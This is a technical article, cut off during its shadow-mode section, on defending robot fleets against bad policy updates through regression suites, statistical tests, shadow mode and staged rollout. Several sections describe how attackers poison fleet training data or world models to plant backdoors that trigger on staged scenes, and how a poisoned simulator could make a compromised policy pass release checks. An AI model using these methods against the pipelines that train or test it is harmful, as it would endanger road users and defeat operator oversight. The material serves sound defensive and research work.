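# Regression testing, shadow mode and staged rollout as defences against corrupted robot fleet updates

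## How a robot fleet retrains its policy and how an update goes bad

A robot fleet is a group of machines, such as robotaxis, delivery robots or warehouse arms, that one operator runs on shared software. The operator uses recordings from the machines at work to train a new version meant to be better, then sends it back to the machines. Sometimes the new version is worse, which can be because an engineer made a mistake, the recordings were poor, or an outsider tampered with what the machines saw. Operators guard against bad updates with a series of tests and a gradual release, which have to work whatever the cause.

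### The policy and its versions

A robot's policy is the trained model that turns sensor readings, and any instructions, into actions, such as a path for a car to drive or a joint movement for a robot arm. Many recent robot arms use a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *π0*, the model used in the 96-robot experiments in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), is a vision-language-action model that also takes in measurements of the robot's own body and outputs movements in short continuous chunks.

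Driverless cars have a comparable model on board. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in several US cities, outlines its model in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar readings, and a slower vision-language part interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo trains this as a large "teacher" model, then distils it into a smaller "student" that fits in the car. A release team has to test the student, because it does the driving. A separate validation layer on the car, outside the policy, checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

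The deployed policy is the version the fleet runs now, and the candidate policy is the retrained version waiting for release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's account of its release review, defines a candidate as a specified combination of hardware and software on one type of vehicle for one type of use. A policy that has passed review on one type of vehicle has therefore not yet passed on another.

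### The fleet learning loop

The fleet learning loop is the cycle of collecting field data, selecting and labelling it, retraining the policy, testing it and releasing it to the fleet. Two Waymo posts together describe the company's version of this loop.

Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week without a human driver. An evaluation model called the Critic goes through the logs and flags driving that could have been better, and riders and local communities also send in complaints and comments. Waymo then extracts the relevant recordings and labels them with automatic software, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. For the flagged events, it also generates better alternatives to what the car did and uses them as training data. The retrained version then drives in a simulator while the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. Waymo sends a new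 version to the cars only after it passes a final safety review, and their driving starts the cycle again.

Waymo's final review of an update has twelve criteria. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates as to a new city or a new vehicle. The criteria that Favarò and colleagues set out include predicted collision rates against a human benchmark, compliance with the rules of the road, and a comparison of the new release's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases. The cybersecurity criterion covers the chance that an attacker gets into the service and the harm that would follow, but its published wording does not mention training data. Waymo left the numerical targets out of the paper, so outsiders cannot tell what results a release needs to pass.

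Two features of this loop matter for security. First, the fleet records far more than anyone trains on, and a scene influences the next policy only if the Critic or a person selects it. Second, the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength because an improvement in one carries over to the others. However, a defect in the shared base may also affect both the driving model and the Critic that evaluates it. Waymo does not discuss that possibility in either post.

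Other robots learn in much the same way. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a vision-language-action model starts from data that people collected, is deployed to a fleet, gathers experience on its own, learns from a mixture of new and old data, and is deployed again. Pooling experience can speed up learning, which helps explain why companies do it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that with a system called SOP, one robot needed about 174 minutes to reach 80% success, while four robots needed 72. The survey also defines the loop formally. Turn *k* has accumulated data *D<sub>k</sub>*, a current policy *π<sub>k</sub>*, a simulator, and a held-out evaluation set collected under conditions that training never sees. The held-out set is easy to neglect in practice, but if the test scenes come from the same stream as the training scenes, the test will share any faults in that stream.

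### One release, every machine

Operators train one policy and copy it to every machine because, if each machine learned separately, they would have thousands of policies to test, and what one car learned on a street would not reach the others. But copying also spreads any mistake in the policy to the whole fleet.

Waymo can copy new software to its cars quickly because it owns them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the company began updating 3,871 cars on 16 June 2026, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. The fleet has since grown, and Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a recall at the end of November covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Research fleets can be less uniform. In *Learning from Fleet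 Experience*, robots on the same task share a policy but may run different versions of it during learning. An operator who does this needs to log which version produced each recording.

The worked examples use a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drive 150 miles a day, or 450,000 miles a day in total. This is close to Waymo's real fleet, which the company has reported drives over 4 million miles a week. That is around 570,000 miles a day, or nearly 150 for each car if spread over the 3,871 cars in the June update.

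Exposure means the miles, hours or encounters with a given scene over which somebody has observed a version. If a scene turns up once in a million miles, the example fleet meets it about every two days, while a single car would need about 18 years. Total mileage can also mislead, because it includes only the scenes that happened to occur on the road. Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but those miles included no exposure to an object that nobody had yet put beside a road.

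### Three ways an update goes bad

A corrupted update is a candidate policy that a fault or manipulated training data has made worse, whether or not anyone has noticed.

With an engineering fault, the harm comes from a change to the code, the model design or the training, and the data may be good. A Waymo release of August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then set off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists all 3,067 cars on that software as having the defect. Nobody had hidden the fault, and it appeared whenever a car met the kind of school bus stop that triggered it.

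Poor data does its damage more widely. Labels may be wrong, a sensor may have drifted, or the recordings may come from the wrong place. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw the effect of location in a driving simulator, where a traffic-light classifier scored 99.57% in the town where it had trained but only 65.51% in another. A loss that large is hard to miss. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) likewise argues that a model is unlikely to reach production if broad, deliberate sabotage has visibly hurt its performance. But an operator may need a great many test runs to tell a small, broad loss from chance.

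Poisoned data is training data that someone has manipulated to change what the policy learns. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) models an attacker who adds a set *Δ* of injected, altered or mislabelled samples to the company's dataset *D*, so that the company trains on *D′ = D ∪ Δ*. The size of *Δ* is limited by a budget *ε*. The attacker wants the trained model to perform as badly as possible, either on all inputs or on a chosen subset, while keeping *D′* close enough to *D* to pass data validation.

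The attack on a chosen subset can produce a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The trigger can be an object, a scene, a phrase or a state of the robot, such as an unusual starting position of the arm. Without the trigger, the policy behaves normally.

This difference determines how much ordinary testing can achieve. More exposure will eventually reveal an engineering fault or the effects of poor data, because the scenes that expose them occur naturally, but a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger can stay hidden for any number of ordinary miles. In every case, the release team sees the same thing, a new version and a set of test results.

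### Measuring a backdoor

Three rates describe a backdoor attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training data the attacker manipulated. The clean success rate is the share of tasks the policy completes when no trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered runs in which the policy does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose a company retrains its policy on 10,000 recorded episodes, 100 of which an attacker has arranged, for a poisoning rate of 1%. The candidate policy completes 940 of 1,000 ordinary test runs, a clean success rate of 94%. The deployed policy completed 945, but that difference is well within what chance would produce. A researcher who knows the trigger then adds it to 100 further runs. The candidate does what the attacker wanted in 80 of them, an attack success rate of 80%, and completes its task in the other 20.

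The company does not know the trigger. If the trigger appears in one run out of 10,000, the policy's overall success rate falls from 94% to about 93.993%, a drop too small to show up on a dashboard.

These numbers are plausible. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data and reached average attack success rates of 75% to 80%. *AttackVLA* (2025) fixes the poisoning rate at 4%, and the main runs in *State Backdoor* (2026) use 10%.

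Papers on backdoor attacks define attack success rate differently. In *State Backdoor*, it is the share of triggered episodes in which the robot fails its task. *AttackVLA* reports this kind of untargeted rate separately from a targeted rate, which counts only the runs where the robot carries out the attacker's chosen sequence of actions. Robots also fail for ordinary reasons, so the untargeted rate includes failures that the backdoor didn't cause. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* found that OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, failed 32.3% of its tasks on average with the trigger in view, even after training only on clean data. An untargeted rate of 40% for that model would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor. A better measure is how far the rate exceeds that of an unpoisoned policy in the same scenes.

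### The attacker

The attacker assumed throughout can stage scenes or behaviour that the fleet records, but has no access to the company's code or training computers. For example, the attacker can park a van, hang a sign, walk into a crossing or drive oddly in front of a robotaxi.

*Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) gave an early demonstration that training data can be corrupted even when the labels are correct. The attacker rents electronic billboards near traffic lights in a town where cars are still collecting training data, and shows a different animal for each colour of the light. Honest labellers record the colours correctly, but the classifier learns to rely partly on the animals. Once the cars are in service, the attacker swaps the pictures. In simulation, billboards at 3 of the town's 37 lights were enough to cut accuracy from 98.25% to 77%. The experiment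 tested one small classifier, which is much simpler than a whole driving policy.

Driving behaviour may be a more direct way to corrupt training data than altered scenery. A model that predicts where other cars will go learns from where they went, so a person driving one of those cars supplies both the example and, in effect, its label. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) builds poisoned driving trajectories meant to look natural. Its attacker has no access to the model or its training but inserts samples directly into the dataset. Performing the same manoeuvres in traffic would be harder.

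How hard it is to poison the training data depends on how the company selects recordings. To fill 1% of the example fleet's weekly recordings, an attacker would have to stage 31,500 miles of driving, which is impractical. Filling 1% of a selected set of 10,000 episodes takes only 100 staged events, provided the company's software picks them, and such software is designed to pick out unusual events. However, the attacker cannot see which recordings the company kept. Older data also dilutes the new data, so mixing those 10,000 episodes with 90,000 earlier ones cuts the poisoning rate to 0.1%. Where the company writes its own corrected behaviour for a flagged event, as Waymo does, the attacker can stage the scene but cannot choose the behaviour the policy is trained on.

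Some published attacks assume an attacker with much more access. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), the attacker can write to the training data, for instance through a compromised logging path or as an insider. The attacker in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) is a malicious supplier of robot training recordings who can also inspect one of the customer's models. These results show what a policy can be made to learn, but they overstate what a stranger at the roadside could do.

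### The release checks

A release check is any step that can stop a candidate policy. There are four, in this order:

1. The regression suite is a fixed and growing set of tests that the candidate policy must pass without doing worse than the deployed policy.
2. In shadow mode the candidate policy runs on live or recorded inputs without controlling the machine, while engineers compare its choices with those of the deployed policy.
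3. At the approval review, people with the authority to refuse a release weigh the evidence and decide whether it may begin.
4. In the canary stage a small part of the fleet, the canary group, runs the candidate policy first, and engineers compare it with a control group on the old version.

If a bad version gets past all four, the operator can still roll machines back to an earlier version, but only once somebody has noticed that something is wrong.

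## Building a simulation regression suite for a retrained policy

Before a candidate policy controls a live machine, engineers run it and the deployed policy through the same simulated scenes and look for anything the candidate does worse. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Decide which to replay from recordings and which to simulate in full.
3. Set the pass marks before anyone has seen a result.
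4. Run both versions on the same scenarios.
5. Investigate the differences.
6. Add every new failure to the suite, so that all later versions face it too.

Much of the public detail comes from Waymo. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company tests its cars in near-collisions. Robot arms go through the same steps, but the scenes are different and the real-world trials are much safer.

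### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario fixes where the machine starts, what else is in the scene and how everything else moves. The team can start with past failures. After the school bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, a suite needs scenes in which the car has already stopped for a bus and has to stay stopped. One copy of the incident is not enough, because a retrained network may learn that street without learning the rule. The team should vary the road, the light, the distance to the bus and the number of children crossing.

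Developers can use traffic rules to write tests for failures that have not happened yet. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin scored a driving system against eleven requirements, including stopping at red lights, yielding to emergency vehicles and not blocking other cars.

Other scenarios come from conflicts that somebody else starts, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo's collision avoidance testing covers only conflicts of this kind. Kusano and colleagues combined types of road user, manoeuvre and road layout, dropped the combinations that cannot produce a conflict, and checked the rest against police crash records and recordings of human near-crashes. When Waymo was preparing to move from the Phoenix suburbs into San Francisco, its recordings showed crowds of more than 20 pedestrians 50 times as often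 in the city. In response, its engineers staged test-track scenarios in which pedestrians break out of a crowd.

Even this list did not cover 106 (25%) of the 419 simulated collisions that Kusano and colleagues reviewed. Each simulation showed what might have happened if a test driver had not taken over. Of the 106, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Waymo had more than ten years of road testing by then, so a company with less testing experience would probably miss more.

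The suite also needs random samples of ordinary driving, because a policy could handle every emergency and still brake for no reason on empty streets. Waymo's collision scenarios are not weighted by how often each occurs, so they cannot be used to estimate a crash rate. To estimate one, Waymo re-drives recorded trips in simulation with the new software and compares the resulting collision rates with human benchmarks. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls this method simulated deployments.

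For a warehouse arm, past failures might be crushed boxes and dropped bottles. The rules are force limits and zones the arm must not enter. A conflict could be a person reaching into the bin or moving the object during a grasp. The ordinary sample is a random draw from last month's orders. If the arm takes written instructions, each task should appear in several wordings.

A suite with hard scenarios still needs easy ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight open autopilots and found that most could pass a difficult version of a manoeuvre and then fail an easier one. They also warn against tests that no vehicle could pass, such as a cut-in too close for the car to brake in time, and tests that almost any vehicle passes. For example, a car that meets a green light at a comfortable speed passes whether or not it has detected the light.

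### Replay or closed-loop simulation

An open-loop test feeds the policy recorded inputs, which its outputs cannot change. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change the scene it must handle next.

Suppose the deployed policy once slowed down to let a van merge, and the candidate policy would have sped up. In a replay, the van moves into the gap as it did originally, and the next camera frame still shows the view from the car's recorded position. The engineers learn that the candidate would have accelerated, but not whether the van would have given way or hit the car. Waymo calls replay "insufficient" because the recorded traffic does not react to what the car does.

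Open-loop replay scores can also overrate or underrate a policy. A robot arm's predicted movement may differ from the recorded one by only a few millimetres at each step and so score well on average, but on a real robot those errors can add up and take the gripper somewhere the recording never went. Another policy may score badly because it constantly differs from the recording, yet still complete the task by a different route.

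Replay is still useful because it takes little compute and is repeatable. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo's planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but in a live simulation the timing of the inputs varies between runs. *DeFT* records the messages that reach the planner during simulated crashes and feeds them back to the planner alone. This reproduced all 658 collision failures every time and cut reproduction time by 44% to 78%. The method needs a separate planning module. With a policy that is one large network, a team can do something similar by replaying the camera frames, but it must hold constant any random numbers the policy uses.

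It makes sense to run replay tests first, reject candidates that make obviously bad choices, and run closed-loop tests only on the rest. For most conflicts in Waymo's collision tests, drivers act out the scene on a track while a car records real sensor data, and the simulator then uses that data to run the new software. Engineers can change the other vehicles' positions or speeds in simulation to make the conflict tighter without endangering anyone. They simulate the sensor data entirely for scenes that are too dangerous to stage or need something the track lacks, such as a light rail crossing.

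### Waymo's human model as a pass mark

Some near-collision scenarios would end in a collision whoever was driving, so a pass mark of zero collisions would be unusable. Kusano and colleagues instead compare the car with a simulated human driver who is sober and looking at the hazard, a model they call NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict").

The model's reaction time comes from data on real drivers, and Waymo sets a faster one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever gives the best outcome, although a real driver has to choose one. The model is also always attentive, which no real driver is. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it was responding to someone else's mistake.

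The test works like this:

1. Run the candidate policy and the human model through each scenario.
2. Record whether each one collides.
3. Estimate from the speed and angle of impact how likely a serious injury is. The event counts as serious at 5% or more for a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.
4. Add up collisions and serious events within each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, and within two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists.
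5. Pass the candidate only if it does at least as well as the human model on both counts in every group.

Suppose one group has 400 scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The human model collides in 60 of them and causes 20 serious events. A candidate policy with 52 collisions and 22 serious events fails, even though it hits fewer people, and a good result in another group does not offset the failure.

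Scenarios that are trivially easy or impossible don't help compare the car with the human model, because both get the same result. Waymo therefore tests each group of scenarios by giving the human model several reaction times and checking whether its failure rate changes by a statistically significant amount. If it does not, the engineers add scenarios to the group.

Waymo's evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists, and the software passed. Waymo aims to finish such an evaluation within several weeks of choosing a candidate. An operator that retrains weekly would need a smaller suite or more computers.

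The human model is a fixed standard, so testing against it alone can miss a regression. If the deployed policy is far better than the human model, the candidate policy can be much worse than the deployed one and still pass. A release team therefore needs both a minimum that every version must meet and a limit on how much worse than the deployed policy the candidate may be in each group. An arm operator can set the minimum from the damage and stoppage rates that the customer accepts.

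### Why retraining complicates the comparison

Regression testing comes from ordinary software, where an engineer who edits the parking code can often rerun only the parking tests. Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025), in *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 122 studies on choosing, ordering and trimming such tests. They argue that the approach depends on changes having local effects, and that in robots even a small change can spread through perception, planning and control. Only 22 of the studies were about machine learning systems, and another 12 were hybrids.

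Retraining can change every weight in the network, so it can affect behavior unrelated to the new data. For example, training on new recordings of construction sites may improve driving near cones but worsen it near school buses, and nobody can tell this from reading the code. It therefore isn't safe to skip any part of the suite, even tests of behavior that the retraining wasn't meant to change.

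*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Khatiri, Birchler and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts from the shape of a road whether a simulated car will leave its lane. Running only the tests the model rated risky found about a third more failures than random selection. But the model did worse when trained on one driving system and used on another. A retrained policy poses a milder version of that problem, so it makes sense to use such a model to decide which tests run first but not which tests to drop.

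An overall pass rate can also hide damage. Suppose a suite has 10,000 scenarios, 100 of which involve school buses. The deployed policy passes 98 of the school bus scenarios and 9,405 of the others, for an overall rate of 95.03%. The candidate policy passes only 60 of the school bus scenarios but 9,455 of the others, so its overall rate is 95.15%. A team that looked only at the overall rate would release the candidate. This is why Waymo scores 35 groups separately, though a group that is too broad can hide a local loss in the same way.

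### Simulators that give different results on repeated runs

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody has changed the software or the scenario. Some of the variation is deliberate, such as random pedestrian behaviour, and engineers can reproduce it by fixing the random seed. The rest comes from the simulator, because many simulators run on game engines that carry out several calculations at once, and the order in which these finish can differ between runs.

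Osikowicz and colleagues measured how many scenarios were flaky in two widely used open-source simulators. In CARLA, they ran a leading research driving system on a benchmark of 220 short routes, each with one dangerous event, and 43.6% of the scenarios were flaky. The test for collisions with other vehicles was among the worst affected. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The two experiments used different driving systems and different scenarios, so the simulators may not account for the whole gap.

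Other studies found less flakiness or measured it differently. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found flakiness common across two simulators and five test set-ups. Huai and colleagues repeated 6,158 scenarios with Apollo and found 187 in which a collision occurred on only some runs. In one example, the car cut off another vehicle and hit it in 4 of 20 runs.

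That example shows why one run per version is not enough. If both versions have a true failure rate of 20%, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the deployed policy passes and the candidate fails, which looks like a regression. There is an equal chance of the reverse, which looks like an improvement.

For a release team, running a flaky test many times and recording its failure rate is better than discarding it. A scene that ends in a crash one time in five may be the most important one in the suite. Khatiri and colleagues discarded 1% to 5% of their tests as flaky, according to the 2022 version of their paper, which suits a study of test selection but is a poor policy for a release team.

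The team also needs to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. It can measure this by comparing repeated runs of the deployed policy. Waymo ran its whole collision suite about ten times with identical software. In 95% of cases, a group's collision score moved by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group, and its serious injury score by no more than 0.6%. In a group of 400 scenarios, a difference of about six collisions could therefore be due to chance alone.

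This problem also occurs outside road driving. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a small wheeled robot among its test systems. Delta debugging automatically cuts a failing test down to the smallest version that still fails, which is hard when the test fails only some of the time.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a robot arm completes 90% of its tasks with the deployed policy, and the team wants to notice if the candidate policy completes only 85%. Two choices settle the number of runs. At 5% significance, the team accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. At 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The standard formula for two separate sets of runs is:

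*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680 runs per version

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The last bracket is the square of the difference to be detected, so the number of runs needed rises quickly as that difference gets smaller.

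| Success rate falls from 90% to | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | about 680 |
| 88% | about 3,800 |
| 89% | about 14,700 |

For the backdoor in the earlier example, which lowers the success rate from 94% to 93.993%, the formula gives more than 150 million runs.

Simulated runs can be slow. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), driving scenarios in CARLA took about 13 minutes each on average, and the longest took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. At 13 minutes per run, 680 runs of each version take about 12 days on one machine, or 3 hours on 100 machines. A real arm that needs two minutes per attempt, including putting the objects back, would take about 45 hours to do the same number of runs. The team should alternate the two versions on the same arms, so that a worn gripper or a change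 in the light affects both.

Running both versions on identical scenarios can reduce the number of scenarios needed. The team then counts only the scenarios where the results differ and uses a test for paired results, such as McNemar's. If only the candidate fails in 7% of scenarios and only the deployed policy fails in 2%, about 280 scenarios are enough to detect the same five-point drop. Flaky scenarios make the results differ more often, which increases the number needed.

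A result of "no significant difference" does not show that the candidate is as good as the current policy. Fifty runs of each will usually produce that result even when the success rate has dropped by five percentage points. A non-inferiority test is safer. The team sets a margin in advance, for example two percentage points, and releases the candidate only if the data rule out a larger drop.

### Separating real regressions from false alarms

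Testing many scenarios separately produces false alarms. If a team runs each of 1,000 scenarios many times with both versions and tests each for a difference at the 5% significance level, it should expect about 50 false alarms even when the versions are equally good. Testing groups of scenarios instead produces fewer, but a team that tested 35 independent groups at the same level would still have an 83% chance of at least one.

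The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 scenarios, the team counts a result as a regression only if it reaches 0.005%. This removes almost all false alarms but makes real losses harder to detect. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% in a single scenario takes about 2,100 runs per version instead of 680, so Bonferroni is best kept for a short list of critical groups.

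The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged scenarios, here to 5%. Each test produces a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the versions were equal. The team sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005%, the second with 0.010%, the third with 0.015% and so on. It finds the last p-value that is below its limit and flags that scenario and all those before it. If this flags 40 scenarios, about two should be false alarms on average.

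A team can also rerun the scenarios it flagged. If 50 of them are false alarms, a second test at the 5% level on fresh runs will leave about two or three flagged. The team has to analyse the fresh runs separately, because pooling them with the first batch would carry over the chance results that got those scenarios flagged.

If a candidate policy hits a simulated child in a scene that the deployed policy handled, somebody should review that run rather than let any of these methods decide the outcome, whatever the p-value is.

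### Whether a simulated result holds on a real machine

A failure in simulation may be caused by a fault in the simulator, and one way to check is to run the scenario in several simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems using pairs drawn from three simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. The researchers called a failure valid if it also occurred in the other simulators. When they searched with two simulators at once, 70% of the failures they found were valid, compared with 47% when they used one. Agreement between simulators is still only indirect evidence, since all three could share a mistake.

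Using several simulators can also save money. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict when a fast, simple simulator and a slow, realistic one would agree, and used the slow one only when they might not. Over more than 27,000 runs, this method found 2.1 times as many failures that also occurred in the realistic simulator as using that simulator alone, with 31% fewer slow runs. But the fast simulators skipped the cameras and lidar and gave the software the true positions of objects. An operator that retrains a policy on camera images cannot rely on these simulators, because the retraining may have changed how the policy processes images.

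Evidence from real vehicles points to the same weakness. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks and compared four kinds of test:

- a fully simulated car;
- a real car that received simulated sensor data;
- a real car with real sensors and simulated obstacles added to their data;
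- a real car with real obstacles.

Differences in what the car saw changed its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Only the tests that added simulated obstacles to real sensor data reproduced the failures of the fully real tests. The tests used small cars on indoor tracks, so the result may not carry over in detail to a robotaxi.

For each launch of driverless service, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 of the scenarios on a track, with the same software in a real car and soft dummies as pedestrians and cyclists. It accepts the simulator if it shows at least as many collisions as the track and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs, meaning it tends to stop later. The check tolerates simulator errors only if they overstate the risk of a collision. However, it covers only a small share of the suite and no collisions with other vehicles.

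Friction, soft packaging and contact between objects are hard to simulate accurately for robot arms, but a caged arm handling dummy goods can fail safely. An arm operator can therefore run most of the suite on real hardware and use simulation for rare or destructive cases, which is close to the reverse of what a car company does.

### Investigating differences and adding failures

When a result changes, an engineer has to work out why before deciding whether it matters. Kusano and colleagues describe a new Waymo release that had more simulated collisions than the previous one in a group of scenes with crossing pedestrians. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder, which led to more contacts in the simulator. The engineers judged the new behaviour more cautious, and because the release still met the human standard in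 that group of scenes, Waymo made no further changes.

They may well have been right, but a team that wants to release can usually find a reason why a worse number is really better. It helps to write down the explanation and have someone outside the development team agree to it, so that the approval reviewers can see the numbers and who discounted them.

Nobody can watch every run, so software has to choose which ones people see. Waymo uses its Critic for this, with checks that range from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. An engineer should still watch a random sample of the runs the software passed, because otherwise nobody will notice what it misses.

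Every confirmed failure then goes into the suite, along with variations on it. Waymo also adds newly discovered rare scenarios to its closed-course tests, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022). The suite should keep its old scenarios, because comparing releases requires a fixed set. Partly for this reason, Kusano and colleagues don't use methods that generate new scenarios for each version.

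Engineers who see the same failures in a fixed suite every week will collect training data to fix them, and eventually the policy may pass those scenes without driving any better elsewhere. To detect this, the team can hold back some scenarios and use them only for the final decision. If scores keep rising on the familiar scenes but not on the held-back ones, the policy has probably overfitted to the familiar scenes.

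### Keeping the tests independent of the fleet's data

A test set held back from the fleet's own recordings shares their faults, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose an attacker repeatedly stages a scene in which cars drive through a junction when a certain sign is present. Some of those recordings will end up in the test set, and an open-loop test that treats the recorded behaviour as correct will give the candidate policy a higher score for copying it.

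The simulator can have the same weakness. A world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see next, given an action or a written instruction. Companies now use world models to generate training data and test policies, and Waymo announced one for driving simulation in February 2026. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* describes a malicious supplier who can inspect the customer's world model and sends recordings of safe robot behaviour with imperceptible changes to the video. A policy trained directly on these recordings stays safe, and the harm appears only when the customer gives them to a world model to generate more data.

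In the robot-arm experiment, the researchers asked Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public world model, to generate videos of harmless tasks such as putting a toy in a gift box. The altered images made it show the arm packing a gun or a bomb instead, or putting metal in a microwave. The researchers made 20 attempts for each of nine objects. The attack worked in 5% to 100% of attempts, depending on the object, when the camera position was unfamiliar and the instruction was vague. When the position was familiar and the instruction was specific, it failed every time for six of the nine objects. The videos were too flawed to train an arm policy on, because objects sometimes appeared suddenly.

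The researchers did complete the attack on a much simpler navigation task. They altered 5% of the starting images so that the world model's predictions failed unless the policy chose the attacker's action. Across five training runs, the resulting policies performed as well as clean policies when the trigger was absent and shifted towards the attacker's action when it was present.

These attacks were on training data, and the study did not test whether a compromised world model could get a bad policy through a release check. But the same mechanism could affect those checks. If a test began from an altered image, the simulation could break down when the policy acted safely and run smoothly when it did what the attacker wanted, making a safe policy look worse than a compromised one.

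A release team can protect itself by building part of the suite from sources other than fleet data. Waymo's collision tests are a good model because many come from track recordings, crash records and the company's own analysis of possible conflicts. A robot arm operator can buy test objects and photograph them in its own lab. At least one simulator should use hand-coded physics and hand-built scenes, with no training on fleet data. This matters more when the policy, the simulator and the software that scores the runs share a base model, as they do at Waymo.

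The team should also avoid changing the simulator and the policy together. When a new simulator is ready, engineers can run the deployed policy in both the old and new versions to see which differences come from the simulator. They should report scores on the fleet's own scenes separately from scores on the independent ones. A candidate that improves on the fleet's scenes but gets worse on the independent ones may have learned from bad data, and the team should examine the new recordings before going further.

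## Comparing the new policy with the old one in shadow mode

Shadow mode tests the candidate policy in the situations the fleet encounters, rather than only in the scenes that engineers put into a simulation suite. The candidate does not control the robots, so its mistakes harm nobody.

### How a shadow run works

1. Engineers freeze the candidate policy, then fix the length of the run and the size of difference that will count as a disagreement.
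2. The candidate receives the same sensor readings and instructions as the deployed policy, at the same moments.
3. Its outputs go to a log, with no connection to the steering, brakes or motors.
4. Software compares each output with the deployed policy's choice or, in a car with a driver, with what the driver did.
5. When the difference exceeds the threshold, the software saves a clip of the scene.
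6. Engineers rank the clips, simulate what would have happened next and review the worst cases.

The candidate can run on the machine itself or, later, on the machine's logs. Running it on the machine covers every mile driven and shows whether the new version is fast enough on the real computer. With logs, a team can test several candidates on the same miles and repeat the test, but only on driving it recorded. On-board runs are not limited to large companies. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), two extra scoring models ran on a research car's live sensor data, separately from the car's control loop.

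### Validation and choosing training data

Tesla announced in October 2016 that its new cars would run self-driving software in shadow mode. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that the software would record when it might have avoided or caused an accident if it had been in control. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped to persuade regulators with a statistically significant amount of this data. According to Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’*, the cars would log each moment when Autopilot would have acted and compare it with what the driver did.

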